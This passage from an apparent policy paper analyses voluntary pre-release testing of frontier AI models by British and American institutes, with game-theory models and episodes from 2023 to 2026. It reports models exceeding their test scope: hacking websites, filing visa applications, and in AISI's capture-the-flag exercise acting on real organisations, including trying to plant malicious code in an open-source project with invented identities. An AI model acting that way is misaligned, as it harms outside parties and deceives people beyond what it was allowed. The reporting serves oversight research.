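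The dispute had nothing to do with testing, and Anthropic had already worked closely with testers in both countries. Other developers could conclude from its treatment that the government is prepared to cut off a company it disagrees with, but not that cooperating with testers offers any protection.

Governments could create that link with a purchasing rule. A department might refuse to buy any new model unless CAISSI had received the final version at least four weeks before release. The rule would apply to every developer, regardless of what it had said in public, so it would probably be easier to defend in court than the designation that Lin blocked. At first, it could exclude late developers only from new contracts.

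A purchasing rule has less force against a developer that sells little to the government. It also becomes harder to apply as officials come to depend on a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law and can investigate practices that seem unfair or deceptive. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. They followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

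Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in its models' design. The demand came on the day the company was presenting its planned share offering to investors, when news of an investigation could do unusual damage.

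This case is more relevant to testing than the Pentagon dispute is, since it concerns safeguards and models that misbehaved while companies were testing them. But the reported demands do not cover whether a developer gave a model to government testers, how early it did so, or whether it later sold the same version.

The FTC's powers would also fit some failures of cooperation better than others. If a developer sent testers a weakened model and then advertised that the government had tested its product, the FTC could plausibly call that deceptive. A developer that refuses testing and says nothing about it has misled nobody, so the FTC would have to argue instead that selling an untested model was unfair, and show that this harmed consumers or was likely to. A cautious company may therefore be safest making fewer promises.

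Using the FTC as an ally could also make developers less candid with an institute. A developer might stop telling testers about known vulnerabilities if the information could reach an agency investigating it. The concern is more realistic because Ferguson both chairs the FTC and helps to lead the task force to which companies are supposed to report incidents. An institute could reduce the risk by agreeing to tell the FTC only that a developer had refused access or lied about it, and by keeping technical disclosures confidential.

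### Insurers, investors and customers

Private companies can act on safety information without instruction from the state. Gunningham and Sinclair give the example of a law that makes factories disclose their toxic emissions and leaves insurers, financial markets and environmental groups to respond. Braithwaite observed that credit rating agencies had become a threat to companies with serious environmental risks, because a lower rating can make borrowing more expensive.

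An insurer could similarly charge a hospital more to cover errors by an AI model that no government institute had tested, and the hospital might then choose another model. To set the price, the insurer would need to know which models the institutes had tested and whether the developers had fixed the problems the institutes found. Totals such as "over 30 models" do not help. A public register listing each model, the date testers received it and whether they had the final version would be much more useful.

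Customers may care less about whether an AI model has been tested than timber buyers care about the Forest Stewardship Council's label. A shopper can choose between several similar planks of wood, only some of which carry the label. A software company has only a handful of frontier models to choose from and will notice which ones write better code, so it may accept an untested model if that model is clearly the best. Much of the harm that testers look for would also fall on people other than the customer. A customer who uses a model to write reports loses nothing directly if a stranger uses it to plan an attack.

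### Cooperating to avoid a law

A firm might volunteer for something today because it fears that a legislature will otherwise require something worse. The economists Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, and in a companion article the following year, modelled this for polluters negotiating with a regulator. In a simple version of their argument, cooperation costs a firm c, a law would cost it L, and p is the chance that the legislature will pass the law if the firm refuses. The firm cooperates if

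c ≤ pL

Suppose giving testers proper access costs a developer 2 and a law would cost it 20. If the developer thinks a law has a 20 percent chance of passing, refusing access has an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it cooperates. If it thinks the chance is only 5 percent, refusing has an expected cost of 1, so it refuses. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance is 10 percent.

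A weak threat of legislation can still produce a weak agreement. Segerson and Miceli found that when there is only one firm, there is always a voluntary agreement that both sides prefer to the risk of legislation. How much the firm does under that agreement depends on how likely the law is. If each week of testing costs the developer 0.5, it would accept up to eight weeks when the chance of a law is 20 percent, but only up to two when the chance is 5 percent. A government that only counted signed agreements would not see this difference.

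The law must also be noticeably worse for the developer than cooperating. Suppose the law required the same access that the developer already gives, plus some paperwork, and cost it 3 instead of 20. The developer would then cooperate only if it thought the law was at least 67 percent likely. A minister who reassures companies that any future law will be light therefore weakens the threat.

Segerson's (2018) review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. The threat becomes harder to use when it applies to a whole industry.

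### When several developers share the threat

A law on frontier testing would apply to every leading developer, so each may hope that the others will cooperate enough to prevent it. Suppose there are five developers, each would lose 20 under a law, and each refusal to cooperate raises the chance of a law by 0.04. A developer that refuses saves 2 and adds 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 to its own expected losses, so it refuses. If all five refuse for this reason, the chance of a law rises by 0.2 and each developer's expected losses rise by 4, which leaves them all worse off than if they had cooperated.

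Firms also face a prisoner's dilemma with one another, because each can harm the others by free-riding. Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely when there are several firms.

Some firms may still join. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, considered a government that sets a target for a whole industry and threatens to tax emissions if the industry misses it. They found that a group of firms has reason to take part even though others free-ride. Suppose a legislature would overlook two refusals by AI developers, but a third would raise the chance of a law by 0.3. If two have refused, each of the remaining three knows that refusing would bring it an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it will accept the loss of 2 from joining. The two refusers then benefit from the others' cooperation without joining, and one of them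 may have the most dangerous model.

A government can remove this advantage by aiming the threat at individual companies. For example, it might announce that any developer that refused testing would be the first to be legally required to accept it. A developer that refused would then bear most of the consequences of its decision.

Companies can also try to make a law less likely. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, treats the chance of legislation as the result of a lobbying contest. Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent chance of a law that would cost it 20, and can cut that chance to 3 percent by spending 1 on lobbying. Lobbying and refusing access would then have an expected cost of 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6, less than the 2 it would spend on cooperating. Under this model, a legislative threat is likely to be weakest where developers have the most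 political influence.

### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won, the government set out its plans for Parliament in the July 2024 King's Speech, which repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would follow in 2025. It would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

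Ministers then delayed the bill, and press reports in February 2025 attributed this partly to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June ministers had put it off for at least another year and were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. The government pursued other technology legislation, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. But in July 2026, two years after the King's Speech, there was still no bill on frontier models, and Narayan declined to rule out legislation but did not commit to it.

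Repeated delay can weaken a threat of legislation even if ministers never withdraw it. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the government is serious. A serious government has a 70 percent chance of passing a law in any year, and one that is not serious has a 10 percent chance. After each year without a law, developers can revise their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

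| Years without a law | Chance that the government is serious | Chance of a law in the next year | Most a developer would pay to avoid a law costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 8 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 3.2 |

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how quickly a threat can weaken. Two missed years cut what the government could expect from a developer by more than half. The effect would be stronger if developers expected the law to do little more than make existing agreements binding, as Kyle had proposed.

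AISI still kept testing new models as the bill was delayed. If developers had cooperated mainly because they feared British legislation, AISI's access should have worsened. One explanation is that AISI asked for so little that even a weak threat was enough. Its expertise, or pressure from Washington, may also have mattered more than anything Parliament was likely to do. It is hard to isolate the effect of the delays, because AISI was becoming more skilled and better known at the same time.

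### Federal pressure without a bill

The American government has made stronger demands than the British one but has shown less interest in legislation. In September 2026 AI executives signed an accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding", according to Stan. On 9 October Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about several incidents involving its models. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. The task force's leaders replied that all AI companies must immediately report and correct such incidents, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply.

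The task force held its first official meeting six days later. It commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. It has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

A developer in October 2026 could reasonably have thought a federal testing law unlikely. If it put the probability at 2 percent, the threat of a law costing it 20 would lead it to spend at most 0.4 on cooperation. But it might still have taken the task force seriously. Developers had just seen the Pentagon cut off one company and the FTC investigate two, and officials from both agencies were helping to lead the task force. Developers were therefore unsure what the administration might do next, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought this kind of doubt lets a government bluff.

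The uncertainty is less useful to CAISSI. The October demand was about reporting incidents, so a company could fully meet it without giving testers any unreleased models. Officials also did not say what would count as late notification or inadequate correction. A developer that cannot tell which conduct will bring a penalty may focus on staying on good terms with the White House rather than on being open with testers.

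### Promises that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a system in which developers can choose whether to promise to be safe, and are penalised if they break that promise. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings.

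If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, the payoffs are roughly as follows, in shares of the prize per unit of time. They leave out the much smaller costs and income along the way.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Two developers would get 0.5 each if both were safe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with 0.375. In the main example, Han and colleagues found that when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent, unsafe conduct tends to spread even though both developers would be better off if both were safe. Below that range, the two developers together do better by taking the risk, and above it, safe conduct spreads without any help.

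They then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Developers could promise to be safe before each race, and the promise took effect only if both developers in the race made it. Some kept the promise, some broke it, and some refused to make one. A developer that broke its promise lost speed as a punishment. A loss of 1 would cut its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it would fall behind a safe rival. Developers that refused to promise went unpunished.

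When punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, developers that kept their promises and punished cheats prevailed at risks in the lower part of the 33 to 78 percent range. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without making a promise. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the promise only to exploit rivals that kept it. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the cheats.

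Leaving the refusers alone does not defeat the purpose in the main version of the model. Developers willing to promise act safely only when their rival also promises, so a refuser cannot exploit them. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a version where these developers act safely whether or not their rival promises. They regard the freedom to refuse as an advantage, since punishing every risk-taker would discourage worthwhile innovation when the danger is low.

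That advantage is doubtful for the dangers that testing institutes study. In the model, a disaster takes away the unsafe developer's winnings and harms nobody else. If a disaster could also start an epidemic, a risk that looked worthwhile to both developers might be terrible for the public.

The White House accord resembles the model without its punishment, because the administration has not said what a company would lose by breaking its commitments. An institute cannot slow a developer down, but Han and colleagues suggest that damage to public reputation might serve as a punishment. An institute could cause that damage by publishing what the developer promised and what it did.

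The FTC could add a stronger penalty if developers made their promises in public and in detail. A company might promise to give CAISI the final version of every frontier model four weeks before release. If it then sent a different version, the FTC could investigate the promise as a deceptive claim. Companies could avoid this risk by promising nothing, so government departments could respond by buying only from developers that had made the promise. The departments would have to keep to this rule even when the model they most wanted came from a developer that had refused.

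## Whether developers have given access, 2023 to 2026

If testers win access by being friendly, developers should share more as the testers become more skilled, and should keep sharing even after embarrassing test results. If voluntary cooperation is fragile, developers should stop cooperating when it goes against their interests. Developers have kept and broken enough promises since 2023 to compare these predictions, although few cases test only one of them.

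### From Bletchley to the first refusals

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, several governments and a larger group of developers, including Microsoft and Meta, agreed that states should help test new models before and after release. The summit's statement set no minimum testing period and no penalty for companies that withdrew.

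In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers were asking how long the tests they had agreed to would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk. In April Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access.

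Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The difficulty Clark described would ease as the testers gained experience, but Clegg's objection would remain because a company in a hurry to launch will usually prefer to deal with one government.

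These companies got some bad publicity for refusing access but faced few other consequences. A month after the Politico report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed a new set of safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul.

On 28 May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed a modest sanction in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, calling on the government to name any developer that had refused early access in breach of the Bletchley agreement and to report the developer's reasons. It also asked which models the institute had tested and whether their developers had changed anything as a result. Parliament dissolved for a general election two days later, so the ministers in office never had to decide. The question about changes was more demanding than the list of refusers, because a developer could have stayed off the list by handing over its model and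 then ignoring the results.

By the spring of 2024, most developers had not kept their promise and nothing had happened to them, which seems to support the view that cooperation is fragile. But the institute was only five months old and still hiring when Politico published its report, so a developer could reasonably have doubted that the testers would find anything its own staff had missed.

### How access improved

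Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. In August the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results that November and December. They warned that their time had been limited and that they might have found more with longer testing. By the summer of 2025 both companies were giving testers models without safeguards and internal documents.

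The best evidence for a friendly approach is that developers gave access more often, and gave much deeper access, even though neither institute had gained any power to punish them. Access improved as the institutes hired specialists and developers learned that these specialists could find real flaws.

The threat of legislation might also explain some of the improvement. Labour had talked about compulsory sharing of test results since February 2024 and had long held a large lead in the polls, so a developer could have decided that spring to build good relations with the institute before the government changed. Labour's manifesto, which promised binding rules, came too late to have prompted the testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it appeared only a week before Anthropic released the model, when the test had already taken place. Access kept improving in 2025 while ministers delayed their bill,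 which suggests that the threat was not the main cause.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and other companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, and to be open about how governments were involved in the assessment, "if at all". Under that last phrase, a company could involve no government, provided it was open about that.

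On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Google called the release "experimental" and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller account at the end of April.

In August, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google of breaking its commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it had honoured the commitments and that its testers had included AISI. According to Time, however, AISI received the model only after its release in March.

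Google's defence is plausible under the wording of the Seoul commitments, which did not promise any government a copy before launch. It is weaker given their purpose, because members of the public were already using the "experimental" model and so already had access to any flaw that AISI found. A developer that can choose the label can decide when its obligations begin. A future agreement could avoid this argument by counting a model as released once anyone outside the company and its testers can use it.

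Google received a critical letter about the delay five months later. AISI kept working with the company, and in October 2026 it was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. Either AISI had forgiven a single lapse, as tit-for-tat recommends, or it needed Google's cooperation too much to end the relationship. In both cases, other developers could see that providing a model late carried almost no penalty. The episode supports the view that voluntary access is fragile, although only the timing failed and the relationship continued.

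### American access under pressure

In May 2026, the American centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that these were continuing under updated terms. Five leading developers had therefore agreed to testing. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight, perhaps including clearance of new models before release. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, but they may have heard about these plans before journalists did.

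#### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It created a voluntary review of models that could be used for serious cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests of a model's hacking abilities.
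2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross a classified threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
3. Participating developers make those models available to the government for up to 30 days.
4. The developers can then release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards and that NIST publish criteria for partners.

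Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether developers are cooperating. If a company releases a powerful model without review, outsiders cannot tell whether the company avoided the process or the model fell below the threshold.

According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the order said that the review would not become a licensing regime in practice. Events that month cast doubt on this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the government issued a directive to Anthropic, citing national security, ten days after the order and three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. The two sides disagreed about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, but later restored access.

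#### OpenAI's limited release

Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI's executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework described in the order did not yet exist.

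OpenAI accepted a restriction on a major commercial launch because officials asked for it. No developer is publicly known to have accepted anything as burdensome because of an institute's finding. The obvious difference is that the administration had just shown, in Anthropic's case, what it could do to a company's products. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected a polite request to work well in those circumstances.

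The example made of Anthropic probably increased OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, but it cannot explain all of it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI may have wanted good relations anyway, or it may have worried about export controls before anyone used them.

#### Meta's position

Meta had taken part in the Bletchley agreement, but in June 2026 it was the only major American developer without an agreement to share models with the American centre. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described tense negotiations between Meta's policy staff and the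 Commerce Department. The two sides may have been close to a deal, since Hale (2026) is headlined *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. It is not clear from the public record whether Meta later signed.

Meta's case counts somewhat against the friendly approach. The American centre had presented itself for a year as industry's partner in government, and by May five other leading developers had signed or renewed agreements with it, but Meta still held out. The case does not prove that pressure works either, because the administration announced no penalty and nobody has shown that the pressure produced a signature.

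Meta may also have lost little by waiting. In August officials met technology executives to finalise the review process, which would cover only "closed" models, whose developers do not release the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts those developers with Meta and Nvidia, which were working on open models. The government can test an open model without permission, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. The exemption therefore leaves open models without early testing, although problems found late are hardest to fix in those models.

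#### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the testing framework by its deadline at the beginning of August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework was voluntary and covered cyberattacks. It came weeks after AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies. In September, CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework.

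Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what developers promised or whether they kept those promises. The number of participating companies would not show this either, because a company could join and then submit only the models it expected to do well. The framework may have produced excellent access, but outsiders cannot use it as evidence that developers have or have not given access.

### The September 2026 suspension

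At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic had designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields where AISI most wants to find dangerous abilities. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to other domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

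On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, and that a British official confirmed it on 25 September. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

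The administration reversed the request after private lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it.

The usual figure of 17 days for the suspension is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so AISI may have lost access for longer. By the second report, Mythos 5.1 had been in use in the United States for about five weeks, longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 gives the American government for its own review.

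#### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Butcher writes that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. This may be right, but newspapers reported the missing test two weeks before they reported the request. Officials could have made the request privately before the launch, which would fit Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so the order of events remains uncertain.

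A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", but the record does not fit that statement well. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cybersecurity abilities OpenAI considered "critical", in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have finished reviewing Astra first. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, raises a similar puzzle about Mythos 5, which AISI was able to test even though the American government had restricted it as well.

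Anthropic may also have found the White House request convenient. In August AISI had published an unflattering report about Mythos 5's behaviour during a test, and the company may have wanted to avoid another. There is no evidence that Anthropic thought this way, and it continued to work with AISI on the earlier incident. The company does not seem to have been turning against public oversight in general. In September, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its chief executive called on governments to "pace the frontier", meaning the advance of the most capable models.

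### When a stronger government objects

If Anthropic was willing to share the model in 2026 and withheld it because Washington asked, then a third party made a firm stop cooperating with its regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite did not address this weakness in responsive regulation. Their game has a firm and a regulator, and others, such as a trade union or a campaign group, can join to make the firm comply or to keep the regulator from being too lenient.

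In an earlier example, a developer gained 3 overall from each round of full cooperation with an institute. Suppose its home government now asks it to stop, and the developer thinks that ignoring the request would bring a 10 percent chance of an export order costing 100. The expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which makes cooperation worth 3 − 10 = −7. The developer does better by refusing the institute, even if it is very patient and admires the testers. To change this, the institute would have to raise the developer's gain from 3 to more than 10.

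The 10 percent figure is invented, but Anthropic had good reason to think the risk was real. It had lost its Pentagon contracts in March and withdrawn two models in June, both after decisions by the American government, and OpenAI had seen this happen. The administration did not need to attach a threat to its September request, and none was reported.

Washington and London therefore asked the same companies for incompatible things, and neither cited a law requiring them to comply. On the evidence available, the companies followed the government that could hurt them. This is the clearest support in the record for the view that cooperation without a sanction is fragile. But it is only one episode, and the two governments differed in other ways. The companies are American, most of their staff and customers are in the United States, and they may have felt some loyalty or accepted the security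 argument.

Braithwaite advised weak regulators to find powerful allies. AISI's most useful ally would normally be the American government, which has more influence over these developers than any other. But an ally with its own interests can also obstruct the regulator, which has no control over when that happens. This risk is greatest for a country that hosts few frontier developers, because nearly every company it wants to test is under another government's authority. In 2024 Clegg had already described the American institute as Meta's principal relationship. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that by September 2026 people in Britain feared the American government would become the only one to review frontier models.

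If AISI had responded as regulators usually do when a firm stops cooperating, by withdrawing its help from Anthropic or criticising the company in public, it would have made things worse. It would have punished Anthropic for a decision the company might not have made, and given it another reason to deal only with Washington. The US government was the one that could change the outcome, so the useful conversation was between ministers and officials.

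That conversation gives some support to the friendly posture, because Britain got the request withdrawn without threatening anyone, at least in public. However, much of the case for that posture concerns goodwill between AISI and developers, not between Narayan and American officials. Expertise may also have helped, if American officials valued what AISI's testers could find. The public reports do not describe what Narayan offered or argued.

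Since the reversal, developers can again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the US administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But US officials could repeat the request they lifted, and the 2026 executive order still puts the American government first in line. AISI could protect itself a little by agreeing in advance with Washington on how long an American review may delay a British test.

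### What developers disclosed and changed

Nearly all the public information about these episodes concerns access. Newspapers can find out whether a developer gave AISI a model, and a missing test is simple to report, but they can rarely learn whether the developer told the testers everything relevant or what it did with their findings.

The aftermath of AISI's tests of Mythos 5 is an exception. AISI gave the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately switched on internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general products were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

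Ticong reports that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In one run, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

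AISI published its report on 4 August 2026 and named the model. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It tightened containment and monitoring and paused some external cyber evaluations. On 23 October it published its own analysis alongside an independent report from AISI.

This is unusually good disclosure, because the developer drew attention to an embarrassing finding instead of burying it. The friendly posture deserves some credit, since AISI criticised a model in public and its developer responded by investigating further. But the case was easier than it might have been because both sides had mistakes to explain, including AISI, which had left the internet connection on and no longer does so by default. The incident also involved real organisations outside the test, so neither side could have counted on keeping it private.

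Anthropic's claim to have improved the model is harder to assess. In the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautioned that the simulations did not predict real-world behaviour. AISI was the obvious body to check whether the change held up in its own tests. Anthropic had disclosed a problem and apparently acted on it, but it withheld the pre-launch access to Mythos 5.1 that AISI needed to confirm the result.

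AISI could have examined some of this later through an ordinary account for Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general customers. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the work that vetted researchers can do, so the testers could not have learned much about what the model could do without those protections.

Even less is public about other developers. AISI tested Astra before its release, but there is no public account of what OpenAI told the testers about the model or whether it changed anything as a result of the testing. Google has not explained what it did with AISI's findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On access alone, both companies would rank ahead of Anthropic for September 2026, but there is almost no public information for comparing them on disclosure and action.

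### Scoring promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check developers' promises. It scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments. The White House persuaded 15 of them to accept the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to share safety information with governments and to protect model weights from theft.

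They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company received a point only if it had published enough to show that it had done what it promised.

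The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the higher scores partly reflect which companies volunteered early, and the commitments may have changed little.

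Companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, which covers ways of showing that AI made an image or recording. They averaged 92 percent, but many earned these points automatically because they made no image or audio models. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure is consistent with the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two above zero can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48. Some companies may have better security than they disclose, because publishing the details could help a thief.

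The scores for information sharing are the most relevant to the testing institutes.

| What the researchers looked for | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |

Every company had joined a forum, which required little of it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for government, because they had signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues could see that the agreements existed but not what the companies told the testers, so even this indicator measures access more than disclosure.

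The method can also miss cooperation that a company does not document. Google received no point for sharing information with government, although Politico had reported months earlier that Google DeepMind was the only developer giving Britain something like early access. A company with a low score therefore published little evidence, but it may still have kept its promise.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as much as the companies. The wording was often vague, and the White House created no way to monitor what the companies did. They recommend precise promises aimed at the companies that can keep them, and published evidence. They suggest, for example, that each company report on its progress six months after signing.

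The results fit the view that companies most reliably keep promises that are cheap or profitable. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. None received the point for supporting initiatives to help citizens understand AI. But the study had no comparison group of companies facing penalties, so it cannot show that a sanction would have raised the scores.

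### The developers nobody observes

Most of the detailed evidence about voluntary testing comes from developers that chose to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their work with the institutes, and they were also the two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with government. Very little is known about how reluctant developers behave during testing, because they are the least likely to allow it.

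This can make voluntary cooperation look better than it is. Suppose six developers allow testing and fix 90 percent of the flaws that testers find, while four others refuse testing and would have fixed only 30 percent. An institute would see 90 percent of flaws fixed, but if all ten developers' models had equal numbers of flaws, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 percent. The friendly approach might not work as well with the four that refused.

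The bias can also hurt a cooperative company. AISI learned about Mythos 5's behaviour because it had the model with the safeguards off. A developer that never provided such a model would have had no comparable incident to explain, even if its model was worse. If purchasers or journalists count every published failure against the developer, they will reward the companies that show testers the least.

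A similar selection occurs within a single company. A developer might submit nine models, withhold the tenth because it expects trouble or is in a hurry, and still truthfully say that it had shared 90 percent of its releases. The model that AISI missed in September 2026 was one that Anthropic considered too risky to offer to the general public.

The institutes' published totals do not show any of this, because they leave out how many models were released. The 30 models AISI tested would be 75 percent of the total if the leading developers had released 40 in that period, but 30 percent if they had released 100. A public register of tested models would fill this gap if it also listed the frontier models released without testing, and the institute could compile it without developers' permission.

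## Voluntary programmes in other industries, with and without sanctions behind them

In older industries, researchers can make the comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked, between companies that face penalties for breaking their promises and companies that don't. Chemical makers, power companies, newspapers and airlines have all tried voluntary arrangements, some with a regulator that could step in and some without, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

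### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

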